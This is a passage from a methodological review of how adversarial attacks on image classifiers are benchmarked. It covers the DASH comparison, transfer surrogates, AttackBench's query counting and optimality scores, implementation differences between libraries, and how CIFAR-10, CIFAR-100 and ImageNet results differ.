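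Success after JPEG therefore measures the margin as well as the strength of the attack. A perfect minimum-norm attack would find the closest possible adversarial example, and would probably do very badly in this test because that example has almost no margin. To find out whether DASH has an advantage beyond its margin, Nafi and colleagues could run CW with several values of κ and compare the two attacks after JPEG at the same SSIM.

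### What a replayed test should be called

Carlini also criticised DEEPSEC for testing its defences obliviously, with attacks computed on an undefended model. He compared this to judging the RC2 cipher with a technique built to break another cipher, DES. If that technique failed, it would show nothing about how secure RC2 is. DEEPSEC called its tests white-box, but Carlini argued that any white-box attack, even one not adapted to the defence, must have direct access to it. He described the tests as "non-adaptive, black-box, zero-query, and transfer-only".

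He did concede that it may be of some interest whether attacks transfer to defended models. A replayed test also matches a realistic situation. For instance, a website may compress every uploaded photo, and if an attacker doesn't know this, some of their adversarial examples will stop working. The results are useful as long as authors don't present them as a measure of how secure the defence is.

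The DASH tests should have a slightly different name from DEEPSEC's, such as "white-box on the model, replayed through JPEG", because the DASH attacker knows everything about the classifier and nothing about the defence. Authors who also want to claim that an attack defeats JPEG should add a column for adaptive attacks and give the rival attacks the same access to the defence.

### Transfer tests and their surrogates

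In a transfer test, researchers have to choose surrogates as well as targets. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) ran nine attacks on 181 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, with the usual ℓ∞ budgets. It used 18 of the models as surrogates and excluded them all from the targets, since attacking a surrogate with its own examples would be a white-box test. The remaining targets were 66 defended and 12 undefended models for CIFAR-10, and 17 defended and 68 undefended models for ImageNet.

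This rule removes the surrogates but not models closely related to them. RobustBench has a neural ODE model, built on an earlier Wide-ResNet, that kept 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Examples transferred from that Wide-ResNet helped lower the figure to 64.20%. A transfer attack from the model a target was built on can thus do better than a direct attack, and a target set that includes such closely related models may make transfer look easier than it is.

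Fenaux and colleagues found that attacks usually do better when the surrogate matches the target. Against undefended CIFAR-10 targets, undefended surrogates raised the error rate by 71 points on average, while the best kind of defended surrogate raised it by 22. Against defended targets, undefended surrogates added 2.5 points and defended ones added 7 to 9. The pattern was similar but weaker on ImageNet, where undefended surrogates added 1.7 points against defended targets and defended surrogates added 3.4 to 4.4.

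The choice of surrogate also changes the ranking of the attacks. The figures below show how much the six strongest attacks increase the error rate, in percentage points, on the 66 defended CIFAR-10 targets. The defended surrogate is the one with median robustness.

| Attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| OPS | 4.61 | 10.12 |
| Admix | 4.25 | 15.56 |
| PGN | 3.74 | 16.02 |
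| VNI-FGSM | 3.40 | 17.19 |
| LGV | 3.06 | 6.37 |
| AutoAttack | 1.59 | 12.77 |

OPS falls from first place to fifth, and VNI-FGSM rises from fourth to first. The best result with a defended surrogate is 3.73 times the best with an undefended one. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks severely underestimated transfer attacks on defended models because they used only undefended surrogates.

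LGV is an exception to the matching rule. With the median defended surrogate, it raised the error rate on undefended CIFAR-10 targets by 86 points. LGV continues to train the surrogate at a high learning rate, and Fenaux and colleagues suspect that this removes the surrogate's robustness.

These results partly conflict with earlier ones from Croce and colleagues, who also found that examples transfer poorly from robust models to undefended ones, but reported strong transfer from undefended models to robust ones. Fenaux and colleagues measured an increase of only 2.5 points in that direction. The reason for the difference is unclear.

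Fenaux and colleagues then asked whether a defender should reveal that a model is defended. They compared a game in which both sides choose in secret with one in which the attacker knows the defender's choice. Revealing the choice helped the attacker in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, but never by more than 1.04 points.

They also report that a surrogate's own robustness makes little difference to how well its adversarial examples transfer. Across ten defended CIFAR-10 surrogates of varying robustness, the correlation between robustness and transfer was between −0.5 and 0.5 for each of the nine attacks. With only ten models, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9, so a moderate effect remains possible. The main results are similarly limited because each column for defended surrogates uses only one surrogate per dataset. Averaging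 over 66 targets doesn't measure how much the results would change with a different surrogate.

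## Did every attack get equal effort and correct code?

A comparison of two attacks can be unfair even when both use the same models, images and perturbation budget, because one may get ten times as much computation as the other or run from faulty code. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to control the amount of computation. By testing many versions of each attack, they also found large differences between implementations.

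### Equal iterations, unequal cost

Papers usually state an attack's effort as a number of iterations. Shirian and colleagues, for example, used 100 steps for all their ℓ1 attacks. But the amount of computation in an iteration can vary. Most of it comes from forward passes through the classifier, which compute the class scores, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. Each PGD step needs one of each, so PGD with 20 to 100 steps takes roughly 40 to 200 times as much computation as classifying the image once, according to *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (Hou, Gao and Liu, 2025).

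Other attacks do more work per step or repeat the whole run. Without early stopping, 100 iterations could mean any of these costs:

| Attack | Passes per image |
|---|---|
| PGD | 200 |
| An attack that computes two gradients separately in each step | 300 |
| PGD from five random starting points | 1,000 |
| Auto-PGD aimed at nine classes in turn | 1,800 |
| CW with 20 rounds of search over its constant c | 4,000 |

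### A counter around the classifier

AttackBench puts a wrapper around the classifier. The attack calls the wrapper as if it were the classifier, and the wrapper counts every forward and backward pass. Cinà and colleagues call both kinds of pass "queries". For each image, AttackBench does the following:

1. It sets the counter to zero and computes a hash, a code that identifies the image, so that results for different attacks can be matched later.
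2. It runs the attack's own code, normally with the default settings.
3. It keeps the best adversarial example found so far. Many libraries return the last one instead, even if an earlier one was closer to the original.
4. It stops the attack after 2,000 passes, enough for 1,000 ordinary steps, and records the distance and the number of passes.

For fixed-budget attacks, AttackBench searches for the smallest ε that works. Under ℓ∞, it starts at 1/255. It doubles ε after a failure or halves it after a success until it has one value that works and one that doesn't, then narrows the gap by binary search. It tries ten values in total, which leaves about 200 passes for each.

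The 2,000 passes are a maximum, and some attacks stop much earlier. In the summary of the CIFAR-10 results under ℓ∞, one version of DeepFool used 257 passes and PDPGD used 1,984. DeepFool's low score may therefore come partly from a default setting that ends the search early.

### From a curve to a score

After the run, each image has a distance d, the size of the smallest successful change. It is 0 if the classifier was already wrong and infinite if the attack failed. The robust accuracy ρₐ(ε) under attack a is the share of images with d > ε. AttackBench measures the area under this curve up to a limit ε₀:

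Aₐ = ∫₀^ε₀ ρₐ(ε) dε

An image with distance d counts as correct at every budget below d, so it adds min(d, ε₀)/N to the area, where N is the number of images. The area is thus the average distance, with any distance above ε₀ counted as ε₀, and a smaller area means a better attack.

The reference is a hypothetical best attack whose distance for each image is the smallest found by any attack in the benchmark. Its area is A*. The limit ε₀ is the budget at which this reference succeeds on every image.

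Raw areas aren't comparable between models, because a model with a higher clean accuracy ρ (its accuracy on unaltered images) starts from a higher point. An attack that never succeeds leaves a flat curve with area ρε₀. Local optimality compares how far an attack reduces this area with how far the reference does:

LO = (ρε₀ − Aₐ) / (ρε₀ − A*)

The score is 0 for an attack that never succeeds and 1 for one that matches the reference on every image. The published formula has ρ(ε₀), which would be zero, in place of ρ, but according to the text the intended value is clean accuracy. Images that the classifier gets wrong before any attack add nothing to any term.

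Global optimality is the mean of local optimality over M models:

GO = (LO₁ + LO₂ + … + LO_M) / M

Suppose two attacks find these distances on five images, in steps of 1/255:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0, 1, 3, 4, 10 | 4, 6, fails, fails, 16 |
| Attack B | 0, 2, 2, 6, 8 | 5, 8, 10, 14, 20 |
| Reference | 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 | 4, 6, 10, 14, 16 |

Model 1 labels four of the five images correctly, so ρ = 0.8. The reference needs a budget of 8 to break them all, so ρε₀ = 6.4. A's distance of 10 is capped at 8, which gives an area of (0 + 1 + 3 + 4 + 8)/5 = 3.2. The area is 3.6 for B and 3.0 for the reference. Local optimality is (6.4 − 3.2)/(6.4 − 3.0) = 94.1% for A and 82.4% for B.

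On Model 2, ρ = 1 and ε₀ = 16. The areas are 11.6, 10.6 and 10.0, so A scores 73.3% and B scores 90.0%. Global optimality is 83.7% for A and 86.2% for B, so B ranks first, although A does better on Model 1.

One very hard image can change these scores a lot, because it sets ε₀. If Model 2 had a sixth image that both attacks could break only at a distance of 60, B's local optimality would rise to 97.2% and A's would fall to 61.6%. Each of A's two failures would count as a distance of 60 instead of 16, while small differences between successful attacks would matter less.

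### The main rankings

Cinà and colleagues used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images. They attacked five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, including one undefended model in each group. They tested 102 attack implementations, taken from six public libraries and from the attacks' original authors. All ran on CIFAR-10, but only 35 ran on ImageNet, because some had done poorly on CIFAR-10. The paper gives a total of 815 experiments, but its breakdown adds up to 650 (510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet).

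These are the highest global optimality scores, in percent. The ℓ0 distance is the number of values changed, and "targeted" means the attack tries several wrong classes and keeps the best result.

| Distance | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 98.4, FMN 85.3 | σ-zero 99.8, FMN 87.5 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2, Auto-PGD 90.9 | Auto-PGD 98.0, PDPGD 97.3 |
| ℓ2 | DDN 92.9, Auto-PGD 92.9 | DDN 98.6, targeted Auto-PGD 98.1 |
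| ℓ∞ | targeted Auto-PGD 97.6, Auto-PGD 97.5 | targeted Auto-PGD 99.2, PDPGD and FMN 98.2 |

Members of the AttackBench team also designed σ-zero, FMN and DDN, so an independent replication would be useful. However, the code is public, and the attacks by other groups also do well.

An attack can have a high success rate and still score low on local optimality. Against a CIFAR-10 model that obscures its gradients, Foolbox's version of DeepFool succeeded on 100% of images under ℓ2, but its local optimality was only 0.9% because the changes it found were far larger than necessary.

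The ranking of the attacks also depends on the model. On Wang et al.'s 2023 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, ALMA had the best ℓ2 score, 98.4%, against 96.6% for DDN. But ALMA scored only 37.6% on the model with obscured gradients, which left its mean over the five models at 76.0%, below DDN's 92.9%. For researchers who attack only ordinary adversarially trained models, the scores for individual models are more useful than the mean.

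### The same attack in different code

Some of the largest gaps in AttackBench are between two versions of the same attack. These are global optimality scores for Auto-PGD:

| Test | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | Original code, 90.9 | ART library, 25.6 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | AdvLib library, 95.9 | Original code, 36.2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | AdvLib library, 97.0 | Original code, 39.1 |

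Cinà and colleagues attribute the first gap to the number of random starting points, which is five in ART and one in the original. If each run takes 100 steps, or 200 passes, five failed runs at one budget would use 1,000 passes. Failing at two budgets would then end the search before it had tried smaller ones.

This would make the low score partly a result of AttackBench's rules. At a single fixed ε with no limit on passes, four extra runs can only help. Restarts may not explain the whole gap. Cinà and colleagues report that on the undefended CIFAR-10 model, ART's Auto-PGD scored 95.8% under ℓ2 but only 12% under ℓ1. The original code has a special update rule for ℓ1, so a difference in that rule could be another cause.

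They attribute the ImageNet gaps to the loss. The original code used cross-entropy by default, whereas AdvLib used the difference of logits ratio, which avoids the vanishing gradients that cross-entropy can produce. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test the loss separately. The original code scored 97.5% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, so cross-entropy can't be a serious handicap everywhere. Their table of top attacks also lists the original code and AdvLib as about equal on ImageNet under ℓ2, which contradicts the 36.2% in the text. Running AdvLib's version with cross-entropy on ImageNet would show how much the loss matters.

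Batch size can also affect an attack's success rate. With batches of 128 images, the Torchattacks version of Auto-PGD made one forward pass on the undefended CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞ and never computed a gradient. Its success rate was 5.2%, probably just the images that the model already got wrong. When Cinà and colleagues attacked one image at a time, the same version reached about 98.5%, and they listed it among the best.

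The failed run still has a local optimality of 66.0% in the detailed table, higher than FGSM's 56.2%. An attack that changes nothing should score 0 by the formula, so some of the low scores in these tables may be wrong.

The attacks that DASH combines also came from Torchattacks. With default settings and no limit on the size of the change, the Torchattacks version of CW succeeded on 72.9% of the images under ℓ2 against the 2023 model by Wang and others. AdvLib's version succeeded on 99.9% and Foolbox's on 100%. In the DASH comparison, CW succeeded on 98.90% of the images for the CIFAR-10 model labelled Wang2023, so Nafi and colleagues probably used other settings or other code for that row. A table that includes CW therefore needs to give the library, version number and settings.

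### Default settings or a search for every attack

Cinà and colleagues kept the default settings for nearly every attack but made an exception for CW, whose usual 10,000 steps per round wouldn't fit into 2,000 passes. This simple rule prevents testers from tuning their favourite attack, and it measures what most users of a library would get. But defaults can be poor, and they may suit the dataset the designer used, so a low score doesn't show that the underlying method is bad.

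The alternative is to tune every attack. Each attack then has to get the same number of trials and the same rule for choosing its settings. The tuning should use images outside the test set, because reporting the best of many settings tried on the test images favors those that did well by chance.

In the DASH comparison, it is hard to say whether the rival attacks gained more from their search over settings than DASH did from its learned weights. Computation per image is easier to compare. CW with 100 steps takes about 200 passes, and DASH runs it once in each of three stages, so CW alone accounts for about 600 of DASH's passes. Nafi and colleagues could give CW, PGD and AutoAttack as many passes as DASH uses in total, and separately report the time spent learning the weights.

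*Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) describes its controls more fully than most papers. In its main comparison, the two attacks use the same images, budget, random seed and, where possible, starting perturbation. For another experiment, it gives the number of steps for both attacks and the library version for one of them (Foolbox 3.3.4). Those runs don't all define the budget in the same way, and the paper says they aren't a controlled comparison.

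### Why running time can mislead

Running time affects computing costs, but it depends heavily on the code. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞, PGD made about 1,990 passes per image in both AdvLib and Foolbox, but took 261 seconds in AdvLib and 727 in Foolbox. One likely reason is that AdvLib, unlike the other libraries, can use a different ε for each image in a batch.

The same problem affects the running time of targeted Auto-PGD. AttackBench's ranking table lists 626 seconds, the time for the original code. AdvLib's version took 169 seconds on the same model and had almost the same local optimality (99.4% instead of 99.5%), so the long running time came mostly from the implementation. Cinà and colleagues also measured time on a shared computing cluster and warn that running times depend on the machine.

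Counting passes avoids most of these problems. It assumes that forward and backward passes take the same time, which seems about right here. AdvLib's FAB made over four times as many backward passes as forward ones, yet took 268 seconds for nearly the same total number of passes as PGD.

But passes don't always take the same amount of computation. Hou and colleagues propose a version of PGD that recomputes a layer of the network only when its input has changed enough since the previous step, and otherwise reuses the old result. Counting each of its passes in full would overstate the computation it uses. For such an attack, researchers could count arithmetic operations or measure running time on one machine with equally well-optimised code.

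### Limits of the benchmark

AttackBench covers only gradient-based attacks, so it leaves out Square Attack and other black-box methods. This matters most for the CIFAR-10 model with obscured gradients, which Cinà and colleagues say is vulnerable to gradient-free attacks. The smallest changes that fool that model may therefore be well below the reference.

AttackBench doesn't include CIFAR-100 either, so it has no scores for three of the seven models in the DASH comparison. Researchers can test these themselves with *AttackBenchLib*, a software package by Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues that wraps attacks from several libraries and lets users analyse their own results.

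The scores also depend on which attacks are in the benchmark. In the example above, suppose a new attack C halves the smallest known distances for the first four images on Model 2 and no others. The reference distances for Model 2 become 2, 3, 5, 7 and 16. Local optimality on Model 2 falls to 46.8% for A and 57.4% for B, while the scores on Model 1 stay the same. Global optimality is then 70.5% for A and 69.9% for B, so A overtakes B even though neither attack has changed. Anyone who cites a global optimality score should therefore give the benchmark's date or version.

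Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, reviewed the AttackBench results without adding new experiments. They name σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and Auto-PGD as consistently the best attacks. They advise checking an attack's code before using it to measure a model's robustness, since a weak implementation can make a vulnerable model look safe.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), a later team that overlaps with AttackBench's, object that AttackBench judges each attack alone and gives every attack the same limit on passes. Different attacks succeed on different images, and some stop improving after 100 or 200 passes. They therefore built combinations of attacks, repeatedly allocating passes where they gave the largest gain in global optimality per extra pass. They chose the combinations using 17 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models and tested them on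 13 others.

The combinations' performance against AutoAttack depended on the number of passes. Under ℓ1, they matched or beat it on 8 of the 13 test models with 4,000 passes per image and on all 13 with 12,000. Under ℓ∞, they did so on 10 of 13 with 12,000 passes, and their mean optimality was 99.6%, compared with 99.2% for AutoAttack.

The ℓ∞ lead is small enough for the measurement method to matter. AutoAttack doesn't return a smallest distance, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. Robust accuracy usually falls steeply at first and then levels off, so straight lines between the points tend to overstate it and make AutoAttack look slightly weaker. The reference also came from the attacks available for the combinations and excluded AutoAttack's results. Including them and testing more budgets would make the comparison fairer.

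## What changes between CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet besides the pictures?

In the DASH comparison, with no added defence, AutoAttack succeeded on 78.42% of the images for the CIFAR-10 model Cui2024, 82.56% for the CIFAR-100 model with the same label and 94.90% for the ImageNet model. ImageNet looks like the easiest dataset to attack, but many other things change along with the dataset:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
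|---|---|---|---|
| Values per image | 3,072 | 3,072 | 150,528 (at 224 × 224) |
| Classes | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Training images per class | 5,000 | 500 | over 1,200 on average |
| Accuracy of the top RobustBench model, unaltered images | 93.68 | 75.22 | 78.62 |
| Robust accuracy of that model | 73.71 | 42.66 | 59.68 |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same image size and the same total number of training images, so moving from one to the other changes the number of classes and the number of training images per class at the same time. Moving to ImageNet changes all four, and the usual ε.

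### Resolution

A larger image gives the attacker more values to change. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, calculated how much this should matter before training begins. Under a small ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can raise the loss by about

ΔL ≈ ε · Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

by moving every value as FGSM does. Take a single neuron with d inputs. Its random starting weights normally have a typical size of 1/√d, which keeps signals at a steady strength from layer to layer. The sum then has d terms of about 1/√d each, so it grows as √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the same growth for a wide class of standard networks. In their experiments it persisted after ordinary training and after training with PGD, and faded only with stronger regularisation.

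An ImageNet image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR image, so the same ε is predicted to have seven times the effect. Lowering ε from 8/255 to 4/255 offsets only a factor of two.

The cleanest way to test this is to use the same pictures at several sizes. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* did so with photos of seeds, photos of food and AI-generated images, at widths from 64 to 400 pixels. It trained separate networks for each size, with and without defences, and measured the mean squared change needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had labelled correctly. These are the results for the most robust network at each size, converted to more familiar units:

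| | 64 × 64 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Food, typical change per value (steps of 1/255) | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Food, ℓ2 distance | 1.97 | 5.22 |
| AI-generated images, typical change per value | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| AI-generated images, ℓ2 distance | 0.93 | 1.22 |

The larger images needed a smaller change per value but a larger overall change in ℓ2 norm. They are easier to attack under a fixed budget per value and harder under a fixed ℓ2 budget, so even in this controlled test, which size is more vulnerable depends on how the budget is measured.

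Other experiments rule out some alternative explanations. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) used only two ImageNet classes, dogs and churches, and vulnerability still rose with resolution, so the effect doesn't require a large number of classes. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) kept the network fixed. It enlarged CIFAR images to 384 × 384 for a vision transformer that had to detect images from an unfamiliar dataset. Attacks on the enlarged images did more damage than attacks on the 32 × 32 originals. This makes sense because changes to a small image become smooth patterns when it is enlarged, while an attacker who changes the large image directly can also use fine patterns. Reports of transformers tested on CIFAR should therefore say whether the attack came before or after the enlargement.

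Smaller images don't always make a network more robust. In *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Pan and Zufelt (2020) trained undefended networks on CIFAR-100 at 16, 32 and 64 pixels, and those trained at the original 32 were the most robust. Pan and Zufelt suspect that shrinking the images removes details the network needs to tell similar classes apart. On ImageNet, accuracy under attack was between 0 and 3.1% at every size, too low to show any trend.

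Resolution also affects how well post-processing defences work. When Pan and Zufelt added JPEG compression, models generally kept more accuracy on larger images at small budgets but lost it faster as the budget grew. The drop in an attack's success rate after JPEG compression on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't predict the drop on ImageNet.

### Resolution and detection

Lorenz and colleagues argue that results on small images don't carry over to larger ones, using a stricter definition of success. An attack had to fool the classifier and also get past a detector:

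success under detection = success rate × share of adversarial images that the detector misses

The detector computes how strong each frequency is in the image, then a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) decides whether someone has altered it. The classifiers were undefended Wide-ResNets, trained on ImageNet and on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits labelled here with four hair colours. These are the percentages of successful, undetected attacks:

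| | 32 × 32 | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, AutoAttack at 8/255 | 11.00 | 4.33 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet, AutoAttack at 1/255 | 48.84 | 54.64 | 47.33 |
| ImageNet, CW | 48.33 | 46.00 | 41.33 |
| CelebA-HQ, AutoAttack at 8/255 | 21.67 | 5.67 | 0.00 |
| CelebA-HQ, AutoAttack at 1/255 | 15.36 | 34.27 | 53.25 |
| CelebA-HQ, CW | 52.33 | 47.33 | 49.00 |

At ε = 8/255, AutoAttack's undetected success almost disappears as resolution rises, while CW's holds up fairly well. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack's usual budget is unrealistically strong and that other attacks outperform it even when ε is tuned. But in their results at 1/255, AutoAttack fooled the ImageNet classifier over 99% of the time and evaded the detector at least as often as CW did. On CelebA-HQ, its undetected success at this budget rose with resolution.

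The collapse at 8/255 is therefore mostly an effect of the budget. A 128×128 image has 16 times as many values as a 32×32 one, so changing each value by the same amount probably gives the detector much more evidence, whereas CW changes the image only as much as it needs to fool the classifier.

CW keeps a large advantage against a second detector, which uses the classifier's internal responses. About 6% of AutoAttack's ImageNet examples at 1/255 evaded this detector, compared with 51% to 58% of CW's.

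None of the classifiers had robust training, so it's unclear whether the pattern applies to the models in a typical comparison. A budget of 1/255 is enough to fool an undefended network but would achieve little against a robust one. The attacks also weren't designed to evade the detector, so this is a replayed test. An adaptive attacker could try to hide the frequencies the detector uses. The score also doesn't penalise false alarms. Where about half the attacks got past the first detector, it was close to guessing and probably flagged about half of the unaltered images too.

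### More classes, closer classes

Lorenz and colleagues also ran AutoAttack at only 0.5/255, where success rates are low enough to compare. With the same architecture, the plain success rate was 23.14% on CIFAR-10, 38.97% on CIFAR-100 and 92.78% on ImageNet. If these rates include images that were misclassified before the attack, correcting for that gives roughly 12%, 23% and nearly 90%. Resolution can't explain these gaps, because all the images were 32 × 32. On CelebA-HQ, where only the resolution changed, success rose from 10.91% at 32 pixels to 61.98% at 128, so both resolution and other differences between the datasets can have large effects.

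The number of classes is probably part of the explanation. Suppose we merge a classifier's labels into broader ones after the adversarial images have been made. A change from cat to truck still counts as a success, but a change from cat to dog does not if both are now "animal". Merging labels can therefore only lower the success rate, and using finer labels can only raise it.

Although attacks succeed more often on datasets with many classes, training with finer labels may make a network more robust. *Feature Averaging* (2024) trained one network on CIFAR-10 with all ten labels and another with only two, then tested both on the two-class task. The network trained with ten labels was more robust. The high attack success rates on many-class datasets may therefore come partly from the scoring rather than from poorer features.

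*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) examined which wrong labels models assign to adversarial examples. It reused the 19,025 images and seven undefended models from Ozbulak's study of source images, and collected 289,244 cases in which a PGD or CW example computed on one model fooled another. In 71.1% of these cases, the new label was already among the target model's top five predictions for the unaltered image. If the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other 999 classes, this would happen 0.4% of the time.

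Many of the new labels were also close in meaning:

| Original image | Classes in the group | New label in the same group | Expected if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Hoofed mammal | 17 | 44.3% | 1.6% |

If mistaking one dog breed for another didn't count as a success, only 15.4% of the successes on canine images would remain. An untargeted success on ImageNet may therefore be a less serious error than one on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has a single dog class, so any error on a dog produces a different kind of animal or a vehicle. The study used undefended models and a very large PGD budget of 38/255, so the percentages could be quite different for robust models at 4/255. With a smaller budget, even more of the errors might well be close to the original label.

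### Scoring the size of the mistake

Counting only serious errors can change the ranking of attacks. In *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020) proposed a success rate at rank K, which counts an attack as successful only if the original label drops out of the classifier's top K predictions. At K = 1, this is the ordinary success rate. They tested 10,000 ImageNet images on four undefended networks and summarised the results for K from 1 to 100 as an area score between 0 and 1. PGD scored 0.68 to 0.83 and even FGSM scored 0.19 to 0.70, while CW and DeepFool scored 0.02 on every network.

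DeepFool nearly always just swapped the top two labels, and CW behaved similarly. Both score lower on this test because of their small margin, which also makes CW less successful after JPEG compression. A ranking at K = 5 would suit someone who cares about serious errors, but it would be a poor guide to which attack finds the smallest change.

Mopuri and colleagues also counted success only when the old and new labels were sufficiently different in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses simpler groupings, dividing CIFAR-10 into animals and vehicles, and CIFAR-100 into its 20 superclasses of five classes each. Such groups help show how serious errors are within a dataset, but an error that crosses groups isn't equivalent when there are 2 groups and when there are 20.

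Targeted scoring avoids the problem of easy neighbouring classes by fixing the wrong label in advance. But it doesn't make the datasets equivalent, because hitting a chosen label may be easier when there are 9 wrong labels than when there are 999. Resolution also affects the comparison between targeted and untargeted attacks. In the tests from 64 to 400 pixels, targeted attacks always needed a larger change, but the absolute gap shrank as the images grew.

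### How far apart are the classes?

If two images from different classes were closer together than 2ε, an attacker could alter both into the same image halfway between them, and no classifier could get both right. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this happens by measuring ℓ∞ distances between images with different labels. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, later added CIFAR-100. Here are the smallest distances, in steps of 1/255:

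| Dataset | Two training images | Test and training image | 2ε at the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54 | 56 | 16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 17 | 29 | 16 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 46 | 57 | 8 |

Yang and colleagues tested Restricted ImageNet, which has only nine broad classes, at 64 × 64 pixels after removing a few duplicates and mislabelled images. The full 1,000 ImageNet classes probably include closer pairs.

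The distance exceeds 2ε in all three rows, though only barely for CIFAR-100. *OCCAM* (2024) found 3 duplicates with conflicting labels among 20,000 CIFAR-100 images and 8 among 40,000 ImageNet images, but none in CIFAR-10. The distance between duplicates is zero, so Park and colleagues must have excluded such pairs or measured a different set of images. Duplicates this rare can't explain success rates of 20% or more.

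The smallest distance is also a poor indicator of how hard a dataset is. Park and colleagues labelled each test image by its nearest training image, and the error rates appear to be 82% on CIFAR-10 and 95% on CIFAR-100. (They label these figures as accuracy in their table but describe high error rates in the text, which is far more plausible.) Pixel distance evidently doesn't capture what makes two images belong to the same class.

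### Training data and clean accuracy

Yang and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network with access to the test images. It classified 99.99% of them correctly under attack at about 8/255, compared with 73.71% for the best leaderboard model, which was trained without them. Ordinary networks can therefore be robust on these images, and the difficulty is in learning to be robust on new ones. This suggests that having only 500 training images per class raises attack success rates on CIFAR-100. But no experiment here varies the number of images per class while keeping the classes fixed, so the size of that effect is unknown.

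More data doesn't always improve robustness, either. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı et al., 2025) compared 326 ImageNet models and found that training on the larger ImageNet-21k made transformers more accurate but less robust to adversarial attacks.

Clean accuracy has no fixed effect on attack success. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) fitted a curve to the most robust of 18 undefended ImageNet models at each level of accuracy. On this curve, the ℓ∞ change needed to reach the least likely class falls by about two thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy and increases robustness.

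Clean accuracy also determines which images are included when a success rate covers only correctly classified images. The ResNet-18 in the DASH comparison labels only about 53% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly. A success rate over those images leaves out the harder half of the dataset, which probably makes the attacks look weaker than they would on a more representative set.

### Which comparisons survive

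The choice of robust model can change which dataset looks easiest to attack. The leaderboard figures for the top models imply attack success rates of 21% on CIFAR-10, 43% on CIFAR-100 and 24% on ImageNet, counting only images that the model classifies correctly before the attack. ImageNet looks almost as hard to attack as CIFAR-10 by these figures. With the ResNet-18, the ImageNet rate is 52%, which makes ImageNet look the easiest of the three.

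A table with three datasets therefore can't show which one is easiest to attack, and the size of an attack's lead is also hard to compare across them. DASH leads CW in average success by about 21 to 22 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 on ImageNet, but this doesn't show that its advantage shrinks as resolution increases, since the classes, models and training data also differ.

The table can show whether the same attack wins under different conditions. Within each column, both attacks are tested on the same classes and model, so most of the differences between datasets cancel out. DASH has a higher average success rate than CW on all seven models, which is some evidence that its lead under those test conditions doesn't depend on one dataset. The evidence is modest because, if the two attacks were equally good, there would still be a one-in-four chance of the same one winning on three independent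 datasets, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are closely related.

The SSIM ranking is less consistent, since DASH is ahead of CW only on CIFAR-100. Image size alone can't explain this, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images are the same size. The number of classes, the data per class and the particular models are all possible causes. Nafi and colleagues could test the effect of the number of classes by merging CIFAR-100's labels into its 20 superclasses, retraining the models on the same images and running both attacks again.

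## When does an average success rate inform, and when does it mislead?

On the CIFAR-10 model labelled Cui2024, CW broke 99.80% of the images in the DASH comparison and DiffAttack broke 82.80%. Averaged over all five test conditions, however, DiffAttack is ahead by 82.66% to 78.73%. These are the results Nafi and colleagues report for the two attacks, with the difference added:

| | Base | JPEG | TVM | Ensemble | NRP | Avg. |
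|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 99.80 | 67.68 | 95.51 | 65.33 | 65.33 | 78.73 |
| DiffAttack | 82.80 | 82.50 | 83.10 | 82.70 | 82.20 | 82.66 |
| CW's lead | 17.00 | −14.82 | 12.41 | −17.37 | −16.87 | −3.93 |

The average is the success rate an attacker could expect if the target used one of the five set-ups, each with a probability of 20%. Suppose instead that a share w of the images reaches the model with no added defence, and that the rest are split equally among the four defences. CW's lead is then

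17.00w − 9.16(1 − w)

which is positive when w is above 35%. Someone who attacks a particular website might be able to estimate w. For a general comparison there is no correct value, and 20% is just what comes from having five columns.

The equal weights also count some defences twice, because the "Ensemble" column includes both JPEG compression and TVM. Without that column, DiffAttack's lead shrinks from 3.93 points to 0.57.

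### What each average estimates

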